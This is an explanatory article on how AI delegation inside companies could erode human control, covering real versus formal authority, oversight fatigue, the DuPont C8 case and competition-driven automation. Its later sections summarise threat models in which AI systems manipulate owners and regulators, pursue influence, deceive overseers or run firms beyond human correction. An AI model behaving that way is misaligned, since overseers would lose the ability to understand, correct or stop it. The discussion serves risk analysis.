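# AI inside firms and human control of corporate decisions

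## Who decides in a company, and what losing control would mean

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. People make its decisions, with the work split among shareholders, a board of directors, executives and staff. Firms have long used software to support those decisions, and they now let artificial intelligence (AI) make some of them, from answering refund claims to ordering stock. Whether this could leave nobody in effective control of what a company does is a question for economics, company law and AI safety. The worry is based on two arguments. One is that corporations already pursue profit amorally and on a large scale, and the other is that competition rewards firms that take people out of decisions. Judging either argument requires an account of who controls a company in the first place, because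 even without AI no single person directs a large firm.

### How a company divides its decisions

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its rules are typical. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of shares can ordinarily remove them without giving a reason. Some major steps, such as a merger, generally need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's. The board hires and fires the senior executives, who instruct everyone else.

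Each link in this chain is an act of delegation. The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, a standard rulebook for British companies, let directors delegate any of their powers to any person or committee, on whatever terms they think fit, and allow further delegation. The directors can also revoke any delegation, in whole or in part, so delegating does not by itself amount to losing control. For example, a board that lets a purchasing manager choose the suppliers hands over many decisions, but it can take back the power to make them.

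Owners delegate because no instruction written in advance covers everything. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a set price, who would miss the saving if the market price fell. An order to buy at the lowest price is no better, since the cheapest supplier may sell poor materials or be in trouble with regulators. So the manager gets discretion, and the people above come to depend on what the manager tells them. Delaware's public guide to its corporate law says that directors must rely on subordinates, but should critically read what management gives them.

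Board minutes show how far the dependence can go. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, studied the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. Directors had a single option on 99% of the issues, and they disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. But in 63% of meetings, the board asked for more information, took an initiative of its own or departed from the chief executive's line. According to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), the two researchers stress that they had one year of data from a few government-controlled firms, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

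### Principals, agents and AI agents

When one person delegates work to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to pursue the principal's aims when the principal cannot see everything the agent does. For example, a division manager may favour a project because it enlarges the division or looks good on a CV. Bonuses, audits and the threat of dismissal reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

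The word "agent" has another meaning in computing, where an AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions over many steps, such as ordering stock or sending email, to reach a goal. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) illustrates what developers hope to build with the example of an agent told to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The agent would have to form the plan and carry it out itself, including entering into transactions.

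Hadfield and Koh see a principal-agent problem here too. An employment contract cannot provide for every contingency, and neither can the objective a developer sets for an AI system, so nobody can be sure what the system is optimising. The parallel is imperfect, because most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda and more often go wrong by failing to do what the user meant (*Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026). In another respect, software is harder to delegate to than a person. A manager can ask an employee whether they see why a task matters and correct a misreading in conversation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that with an AI agent, the principal has to spell out such reasons beforehand, in a form that people can inspect later. The agent's conduct can therefore drift from the principal's aims even without a conflict of interest.

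### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. For example, a board has formal authority over a merger, but if it approves whatever the chief executive recommends because only the chief executive's team has studied the deal, the chief executive has real authority.

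Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project out of several, or none. At the start neither can tell the projects apart, and each knows that at least one of them would be very bad. Both investigate. The superior learns what every project would yield with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. Then one of three things happens:

- With probability *E* the superior knows the payoffs and picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes.
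- With probability (1−*E*)*e* only the subordinate knows. He proposes his favourite and she accepts it.
- With probability (1−*E*)(1−*e*) neither knows, and they do nothing.

The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1−*E*)*e*, although the right to decide never leaves the superior.

A superior who cannot judge her subordinate's proposal accepts it because she expects to gain from it, while picking a project blindly could leave her with a terrible one and refusing everything earns nothing. Let *B* be her gain from her own favourite project and *αB* her expected gain from his. Aghion and Tirole assume that *α* is greater than zero and at most one, so the superior's and subordinate's interests can differ but must be close enough that accepting is better than doing nothing. If *α* were negative, an uninformed superior would do better to refuse, and the subordinate's real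 authority would disappear. In a variant of the model, one of the projects would lose the superior money, and she withholds approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out.

If *E* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.5, the superior makes 60% of decisions on her own judgement, the subordinate makes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and in the remaining 20% nothing happens. Suppose an AI system takes over the subordinate's work and raises *e* to 0.95, while the volume of proposals cuts *E* to 0.1. The system then makes 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of decisions. Nobody's formal rights have changed, and the superior may still overrule any proposal. The rise in *e* alone would have brought the subordinate's share to only 38%, and the fall in *E* alone to 45%.

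She may still be better off. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected gain is *EB* + (1−*E*)*eαB*, which goes from (0.6 + 0.2*α*)*B* to (0.1 + 0.855*α*)*B*. This is an increase when *α* exceeds about 0.76. She therefore benefits from giving up real authority if the system's choices suit her nearly as well as her own, and loses if they are further off. Because she now understands only a tenth of what she approves, she would find such a loss hard to notice.

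The two changes also reinforce each other. In the model, the superior investigates until further effort is no longer worthwhile, and the benefit of that effort is proportional to (1−*αe*)*B*. With *α* at 0.8, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that benefit from 0.6*B* to 0.24*B*. A sensible superior therefore checks a well-informed subordinate less, even before her own workload grows. Overload then reduces her checking further, and Aghion and Tirole show that urgency does too, because a superior with less time gives a proposal a more cursory look.

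When the subordinate is a machine, all this is only an illustration. Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and the numbers above are invented. Their subordinate gathers information because he gains from getting his way, and software has no clear equivalent of that motive. "Informed" in the model means knowing the payoffs perfectly, whereas an AI system can be confidently wrong. Real authority is also hard to measure, even among people. One could count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but Aghion and Tirole warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal will not make the proposal. The board may therefore have a good deal of influence that the 3.3% in the Israeli minutes does not capture.

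### From advice to no working check

Firms can hand over decisions to AI to different degrees. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, treats decision authority as a continuum between people and machines. Four levels are enough to compare companies, and a customer's refund claim can illustrate each one.

| Level | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| AI advises | The system recommends an answer and an employee decides. |
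| AI decides unless a person objects | The system posts its answer, which takes effect after an hour if no employee steps in. |
| AI decides and people check samples | The system answers every claim at once. Employees later review one in fifty and correct the mistakes they find. |
| AI decides with no working check | The system answers every claim, and nobody is in a position to notice and reverse a bad pattern. |

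People have long checked each other's decisions after the fact. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without prior approval, and the superior reviews the result and can stop the activity at some cost. She steps in only when the damage exceeds that cost, so smaller errors stand. Checking a sample of refund decisions this way works tolerably, because the firm can later pay a customer it wrongly refused. It works much less well for decisions that nobody can undo.

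A written procedure does not establish which level a firm is at. In human review, a person is supposed to check an automated decision and can change it, but whether this works depends on the reviewer's circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four conditions: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop the action. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that the reviewer must be able to see objections and ask for further checks. Without these conditions, approval may become a formality, and the person who signs may take the blame for outcomes they could not control.

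Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI wears down the abilities it requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop reading them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to this. Skills also fade when the machine does the work, so the overseer is least prepared when the system fails. The work is a position paper, and much of the AI research it cites concerns programmers and writers. It makes the mechanism plausible but does not estimate how often it occurs in company management. If they are right, a firm that starts by using AI only for advice can lose any working check on it while an employee still formally approves every decision.

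### Where control can go

Here, humans have lost control of a firm when they keep at most formal authority and cannot, in practice, understand, change or stop what it decides. The superior who leaves 85.5% of decisions to a machine has not necessarily lost control, since she could hire reviewers, slow the flow of proposals or switch the system off. Much of what people describe as AI taking over a company's decisions is instead a shift of control from some people to others.

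Control of decisions can move up from staff to top executives. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which extends Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to workers paired with AI, treats this as the organisation's choice. The organisation can let workers exercise real authority with AI's help, or centralise AI-mediated decisions in management. A shop manager who used to draw up the rota and now receives one from software that head office configured has lost control of it, although the company has not.

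Control can also pass out of the firm to a software supplier. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) calls this "stacked delegation", in which managers delegate judgement to an AI system whose limits another company has set through training, and they can't inspect or renegotiate those limits. Park tested the idea by giving language models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a defensible alternative that served profit or efficiency. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either halt production or carry on and monitor it. Park then added pressures such as looming bankruptcy and counted how often models that had favoured caution switched to the alternative. Meta's Llama switched in 67% of cases without Meta's later training and in 8.8% with it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 25% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku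 4.5 in 1.7%.

These models were small and have since been surpassed, and many firms would welcome a system that does not compromise on food safety. A manager can also ignore the advice or change supplier. The result matters most where managers have stopped questioning the recommendation, because the choices made by people at the supplier then determine which trade-offs the firm will consider.

Control could also leave people altogether. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them to subscribers and collects the payments, with no manager. He thinks the owners could delegate even the monitoring of such a business to machines. He grants that no corporation today has eliminated managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways that nobody can compute in advance. Hadfield and Koh are less sure that this protects the human role. They discuss a model in which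 the final decision should go to whoever corrects many errors for each new one they introduce. That is likely to be a person at present, but they think better AI could take over that role or leave people out entirely.

When control has moved to executives or to a supplier, somebody can still change the system, even if the staff or the customer cannot. Nobody can once control has left people altogether. That loss may be gradual, because taking decisions back gets harder as a firm loses the people who used to make them. For example, a company that has dismissed the buyers who knew its suppliers can still revoke the software's authority on paper, but it would have nobody to take over the decisions.

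## The argument that corporations already pursue goals without morals

A company can do great harm while people still fill every post in it and hold every right to decide. Some writers therefore describe corporations as machines, and a few say that the dangerous artificial intelligence people fear has existed for centuries in the form of the firm. The argument has four steps:

- A corporation has goals that can differ from those of its members.
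- Law and markets favour firms that pursue profit.
- Harm to outsiders does not lower profit unless somebody makes the firm pay for it. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost of a firm's activity that falls on others and does not enter its accounts.
- Size and long life let a firm do more damage than one person with the same goals could.

If all of this holds, decent people working together may do what few of them would do alone.

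### Goals that belong to the firm

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that corporations have intentions of their own. Each has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules that settle when a decision counts as the company's. French's example is the oil company Gulf joining a uranium cartel. The executives who vote to join may each have private reasons, but if they follow the proper procedure and the decision fits company policy, it is Gulf's decision, taken for Gulf's reasons.

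The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued more formally in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's views can differ from its members'. Suppose a three-member board will install a filter at its factory only if the waste is dangerous and the filter would work.

| | Is the waste dangerous? | Would the filter work? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
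| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's opinions are consistent, the majority opinions contradict each other. The board can restore consistency by basing its decision on its findings about the waste and the filter, but it then installs a filter that two of its three directors oppose. List and Pettit proved that no rule can treat all members alike and all questions alike and still give consistent answers for every combination of opinions.

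In this example the firm ends up more careful than its directors, so having goals of its own does not make a corporation amoral. French, List and Pettit concluded that corporations can be morally responsible for what they do. A tendency to put profit before avoiding harm must therefore have some other cause.

### Whether the law demands profit

Joel Bakan, a law professor, traced that tendency to company law. In *The Corporation* (2004), he argued that directors' duty to serve the company, which in practice means its shareholders, rules out real concern for anyone else. In his view, a firm may protect a river only as a means to profit. Bakan consulted Robert Hare, the psychologist who developed a widely used test for psychopathy, and Hare matched the corporation to traits such as lack of empathy and refusal to accept responsibility. The test is for individuals, so the comparison is figurative.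 Bakan also accepted that managers may be decent people outside work.

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for putting profit first in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that an executive works for the shareholders and spends their money when he pursues social causes. But Friedman also told executives to respect the law and ethical custom, so he did not recommend amoral conduct.

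Lawyers who think profit is a legal duty usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to employ more men and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who were minority shareholders, sued. The court declared that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered a dividend of more than $19 million, but it let Ford go on expanding his factories.

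Lynn Stout, a professor of company law, thought this case had misled generations of students. In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) and earlier work, she argued that the sentence about profit was an aside in a dispute over how a controlling shareholder may treat the others. Under the American business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. Courts will therefore almost never stop directors from spending money on staff, neighbours or the environment. The main exception is when directors put the company up for sale, because they must then seek the best price.

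Stout's reading of the law is stronger than Bakan's, but the argument doesn't depend on a legal duty. Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" but agrees with his fellow novelist Cory Doctorow that the supposed duty to put profit above everything is a "lie". He argues more simply that companies chase revenue because without it they go bust or a bigger company takes them over. On this account, the law gives managers discretion, but they may lose out to competitors if they use it.

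### Corporations as machines

The comparison between corporations and machines is older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. His book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) argues that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that the parts are flesh and blood. Wiener counted armies and corporations among the machines, and he likened them to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, a charm that grants wishes literally, with terrible results. He warned that people who hand a decision to a machine or an organisation will not get the right answer unless they ask the right question.

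Stross compares firms to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that would turn everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only aim. A carmaker and a brewery sell different things, but both need revenue. AI theorists use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of agents with different final aims to need the same means. Stross describes staff as being as replaceable as the cells in a body, and says a company can drop even a chief executive whose conduct damages it. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since real firms have several agendas at once, including whatever the person in charge wants.

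His figures also weaken the claim that corporations outlive the people who run them by generations. Some do, but a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20, which is shorter than many careers.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the novelist Ted Chiang argues that corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields, which no sensible adult would do. Chiang thinks the people in charge of companies presumably have this insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it and teaches them to let the market decide what "good" means. He concludes that the power of companies such as Google deserves more worry than superintelligent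 AI. The Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objects that a resemblance between corporations and superintelligent AI cannot show this, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants does not show that there will never be any fusion power plants.

Daniel Hillis, a computer scientist, goes furthest in denying that anyone is in control. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) described governments and corporations as "semi-autonomous constructions" that people designed to serve themselves. Hillis (2019) later argued, in *Emergences*, that corporations have developed goals that differ from those of their founders, shareholders, staff and customers. His example is the conspiracy groups on Facebook, which grew out of its business model without anyone at the company deciding to encourage them. He also cites Ashby's law,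 a principle of cybernetics that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls, and infers that no individual can control a large firm. That may be true of steering everything a firm does, but a regulator can stop a single activity, for example by banning a chemical, without matching the firm's complexity.

After Hillis's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik told him that people had on average become healthier and safer since large corporations and nation states appeared. Hillis answered that the outcome depends on the balance of power, which he thought technology was shifting towards corporations. Cars show how both can be right. Stross blames them for about one and a quarter million deaths a year, but also notes that regulation led to seat belts and crumple zones. A firm pursuing profit can do a great deal of good where customers pay for it. The argument is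 strongest for harm that the firm doesn't have to pay for.

### DuPont and C8

The American chemical company DuPont did harm of this kind for six decades. It made the non-stick material Teflon with the chemical PFOA, also known as C8. By 2003 its plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew and what it stood to gain.

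By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down and built up in the body. In 1981 it monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, and two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but did not alert the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 it had employees quietly collect tap water from the area, and the samples contained C8.

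That May, the nine heads of DuPont's business units met with scientific and legal staff. They could stop using C8, keep using it and burn the waste, or keep using it and do nothing about the waste. The business heads understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. DuPont chose to keep using C8 without burning the waste, and more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, in 1984 dollars:

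| Quantity | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from using C8 | $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of people nearby | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements DuPont later paid | about $100 million |
| Cost of burning the waste | $18.8 million |

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, so prevention would have cost about a twentieth of the harm. The estimate of harm is deliberately low, because it covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out environmental damage. Even someone who thinks Teflon was worth some pollution should have wanted the incinerator.

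The calculation was different for shareholders. Polluting saved $18.8 million and had an expected cost of *p* × $100 million, where *p* is the chance of being caught, so it paid whenever *p* was below about 19%. If DuPont had faced a bill for the whole $369 million, polluting would have paid only when *p* was below about 5%.

Delay accounts for much of the gap. The known payments came to more than $1.1 billion, but the largest, $670 million, came due in 2017. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, it was worth about $31 million in 1984. The threshold also depends on how long the incinerator would have run. The $18.8 million figure is consistent with a running cost that never ends, but if the cost stopped in 2013, when DuPont gave up C8, the threshold would drop to roughly 15%.

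Nobody knows what chance the managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19%, because DuPont's eventual defeat took four unlikely events, and four independent events with even odds all happen only 6.25% of the time. This argument is limited because it gives the odds of only one route to court, and there may have been others. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report old risks without the full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, so companies had evidently often withheld such information and seldom been punished for it.

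The documents do not show anyone calculating the 19%, nor do they clearly show that senior managers consciously decided to hurt people. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was no health hazard, though it left out key findings. Shapira and Zingales show that a manager who cared only about shareholders could rationally have made DuPont's choice. Most of the directors also had a bonus plan tied to the company's earnings.

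Humans kept control of DuPont in the sense used here, because people made the decision and could have reversed it. But the scientists who understood the danger lacked the authority to stop production, and the documents do not show the directors, who had that authority, taking part. Robert Bilott, the lawyer who beat DuPont, questioned its chief executive under oath and got the impression that the executive had not known. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over C8 and the heads of the business units had real authority.

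### Why nothing deterred it

Societies normally rely on lawsuits, regulation and reputation to hold firms accountable for the harm they do. All three failed against DuPont for decades, mainly because the company and its supplier, 3M, had almost all the information about C8.

People cannot sue over a chemical they have never heard of. The first to sue were the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. They found Bilott, who usually defended chemical companies, only through a family connection. Meanwhile, DuPont worked to limit the evidence. An in-house lawyer held workshops on what not to write down, and when scientists asked in 1991 for money to study exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales argue that larger fines would not have solved this problem, because they give a firm even more reason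 to hide what it knows.

Regulators depended on the same information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of substantial risk, and in practice that evidence had to come from the companies. DuPont reported C8 under several names. When it measured levels above its own safety limit, it raised the limit from 1 part per billion to 150. A state official signed an agreement with DuPont over the pollution, then joined the consulting company that DuPont hired to carry out the agreement.

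The press took an interest in 2003, by which time 19 of the 29 people who had sat on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched three decades of news coverage for the executives named in the documents and found mentions of only the chief medical officer, whose department had wanted to stop. Charles Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, went on to chair Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability. Other research suggests that companies' reputations suffer little when they harm outsiders rather than their own customers or investors.

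Asking DuPont's shareholders would probably not have helped either. One large shareholder had a great deal to lose from a clean-up, and the others would have voted without knowing the facts.

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a respected, long-established company seemed unlikely to behave this way. The case therefore shows that a good reputation is no safeguard, but not how often firms find harm profitable. They think deterrence works much better when the harm is immediate, certain and concentrated on a few victims, as when a factory explodes and everyone knows the same day whom to blame.

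### What firms cannot do because people staff them

Calling corporations superintelligent overstates what they can do. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site with much of its material written by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes tasks that many people can share from tasks that they cannot. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010 would have played only about as well as its best player. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* makes the same point about the computer game StarCraft, where a firm could do little more than hire the best humans. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* describes companies as strong examples of collective intelligence that are superintelligent only in a limited sense.

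The Arbital entry also suggests that firms pursue profit less single-mindedly than a paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because it could send him to prison. A company might gain from the murder of a rival's chief executive, but the people who arranged it would bear the risk and get only part of the benefit. Even tobacco companies are made up of people who might refuse an order that would destroy everyone, including themselves.

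These are good reasons to think corporations are less dangerous than a superintelligent machine, but nearly all of them depend on firms being made up of people. AI agents could work faster than employees and in many coordinated copies, and the threat of prison would not deter them. The objection therefore weakens as a firm replaces its employees with AI agents.

### Employees as a restraint

Employees can refuse an order, carry it out half-heartedly, resign or tell an outsider. The C8 case depended on a 3M employee who reported concerns about the chemical to the regulator. 3M then announced it would phase C8 out, which alerted Bilott, who worked out that DuPont must be using it too. Emails from DuPont's in-house lawyer, who complained that the company would rather "save some money" than do what was right, later helped the plaintiffs win punitive damages.

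Yet scores of people at DuPont knew about C8, and although some objected internally, none went to the authorities. One said afterwards that he would not go against the paycheck that supported his family. DuPont was the biggest employer in town, so an employee who spoke out might have had to leave the area to find similar work. Internal complaints can work when the problem costs the firm money, as theft does, but Shapira and Zingales expect them to fail when the firm profits from the problem.

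In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

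Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, against 14% in other industries. Shapira and Zingales want similar rewards for exposing pollution. The fraud study covers only frauds that came to light, and fraud often hurts a firm's own investors, who have more reason to act than managers have to stop polluting. The study supports treating employees as one check among several, which works better when the law protects or pays them.

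Employees also restrain companies in ways that are smaller, more frequent and less visible than leaks. Hillis gives the example of a clerk who decides not to apply a company policy because it makes no sense or is unkind. He says this has become harder because firms build the policy into their software, so the person on the telephone cannot solve a customer's problem even if they want to. Employees may still object, but they can no longer act on their objections. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that companies run entirely by machines will be much like today's, only with better and cheaper goods. This assumes that today's companies owe none of their good conduct to the people who work in them.

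That assumption is hard to defend, although employees restrain a company only weakly. A company can replace an employee who refuses an order, as Stross says, but it has to find somebody willing, and the person who leaves knows what the company asked for. An AI agent that carries out the same order may present neither difficulty. Experiments have begun to test whether AI systems turn down dishonest orders, and developers could train agents to refuse them or even let agents alert a regulator. The restraint would then depend on whoever trains and configures the system, who may be the same managers an employee would have to bypass, as the 3M employee did. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis holds that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, partly because a firm that no longer needs their work can act without their consent.

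## The argument that competition will remove people from decisions

A firm could lose the restraint that employees provide without anyone planning it. The second argument for worrying about AI in companies is that managers will hand over decisions one by one because their competitors do, and that each step will make business sense at the time. The argument has five premises:

- AI comes to make business decisions faster, more cheaply or better than people.
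- Human review costs time and money.
- Firms that review less gain ground on firms that review more.
- Owners, customers and governments do not stop them.
- Firms lose the staff and skills they would need to take decisions back, so reversing the change becomes costly.

Software is already faster and cheaper than people at many routine decisions, and companies have begun to give AI agents harder ones. The dispute is mostly about whether competition will therefore remove people from decisions. Someone can accept that competition pushes firms to automate and still reject that conclusion, for instance because a government could require every firm to keep people in charge.

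### What review costs

Suppose a company uses software to decide 10,000 refund claims a day, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each decision. Reviewing all of them takes about 833 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 104 people. Reviewing 1% takes about one person. If the company grows to 100,000 claims a day, full review needs more than 1,000 people, while the software needs only more computing power.

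A review pays for itself when the mistakes it catches would have cost the firm more than the reviewer's time. At $30 an hour, five minutes of checking costs $2.50. If one decision in 100 is wrong and the reviewer spots every mistake, the firm spends $250 to catch each one. If the software improves to one mistake in 1,000, the firm spends $2,500. The wage and error rates are only illustrative, but the business case for checking software generally weakens as the software becomes more reliable. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model checks a well-informed subordinate less for the same reason. This calculation also leaves out losses to anyone other than the firm. When the software wrongly refuses a $300 refund, the customer bears the cost and the firm may even gain.

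Checking a sample works well for common faults. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 100 a day has a 63% chance of including a case on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. But a fault that affects one decision in 10,000 harms about one customer a day, and the reviewer would take 100 days on average to come across it. That may be tolerable for refunds but disastrous for, say, drug doses.

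The cost of review therefore gives firms a strong reason to stop having people approve every decision, but much less reason to dismiss the last reviewer, who costs one salary and can catch a fault that affects thousands of customers.

### Competition that nobody directs

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that manages companies so well that managers let it run their staff. Firms that don't do this fall behind. The mostly automated firms start trading with each other in materials, construction and utilities, until the group, which Critch calls the production web, can operate without the rest of the economy. Its goods are so cheap that lawyers struggle to show that it has harmed anyone. Directors keep their seats but can't tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time everyone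 agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to switch them off, and the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch tells the story three times. Management automates first in one version and engineering in another. In the last, banks automate to keep pace and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules prosper, and the stricter ones relax theirs or lose influence. All three versions end the same way because competitive pressure drives them. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He infers that fixing or shutting down a single company's AI would not be enough, and that societies also need to reduce the competitive pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook,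 uses the story as one of its two forecasting scenarios.

However, competition alone does not explain why an automated company would stop consulting its shareholders. If its AI faithfully served them, the company could trade as fast as any competitor and still ask them what to do with the profits. One possible explanation is that asking takes time. A board might tell its AI chief executive to consult it less because other boards had done so, even if every board would have preferred that they all slow down. How much this matters depends on what the board gives up. A firm whose board approved every contract could lose its business, but a monthly meeting about the company's purpose would barely slow the firm down, so competition gives no strong reason to abolish the meeting.

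Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks competition also changes what AI systems are like. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that evolution applies wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they do. He thinks commercial AI meets these conditions because companies adapt systems to their needs, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. For example, one company may tell its AI agents never to break the law, while another may tell them only to avoid getting caught. The two sets of agents will usually behave alike, but when breaking the law is profitable and hard to detect, the company with the looser instruction will do better, and others will copy it.

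Hendrycks expects oversight to disappear in a similar way, with people checking the AI's work carefully at first and then, after months without a correction, dropping the checks "in the name of efficiency". In his scenario, the company later gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. He calls the traits that spread "selfish", which need not imply a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on his argument, applies the word to AI that helps people build more capable systems that happen to be harder to understand, since this reduces human control.

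The example about breaking the law depends on the odds of getting away with it. DuPont could profit from pollution because the chance of being caught was low. If detection is likely and the fine exceeds the profit, the lawbreaking agent does worse and companies have no reason to copy it. Buyers can also favour honest systems, much as breeders favour docile dogs. Hendrycks's account therefore also depends on the claim that successful agents will deceive the people who oversee them, because buyers could not then reliably choose honest systems.

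### Owners who cannot tell what their firms do

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, sees measurement as the main difficulty. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) points out that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than crime itself, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Christiano argues that AI will widen this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. In this scenario, companies will keep raising profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors will still own the shares, but when they try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers will manipulate them into believing that it worked.

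Some governments may try to stop this, and Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. In his scenario, most people get richer for a while, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. He also describes a more sudden danger, that training may produce AI systems that pursue influence for its own sake. These systems would perform well in training because good performance gets them deployed. Leaders who are nominally in charge might eventually find that their orders have no effect.

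Owners in this story fail to act even though they are not careless. More reviewers would not help them much, because a person with five minutes per decision sees the same measures that the system has learned to satisfy. The story's weakness is that its early stages would be hard to recognise. Christiano grants that they would look much like corporate lobbying and ordinary principal-agent problems, so evidence of companies misleading their customers would fit his prediction and a world in which firms behave as they always have equally well.

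The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel seems to predict the opposite, that AI would tighten control from the top. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would set strategy for each product, review code and negotiate deals according to a single vision. A central AI would absorb everything they learned, whereas the human Pichai relies on filtered reports. Patel thinks the principal-agent problem inside the company would vanish, because no manager would have private aims or poor judgement. In *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, an article from the consultancy BCG, Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025) likewise expect an automated firm to carry out its chief executive's decisions with "zero resistance".

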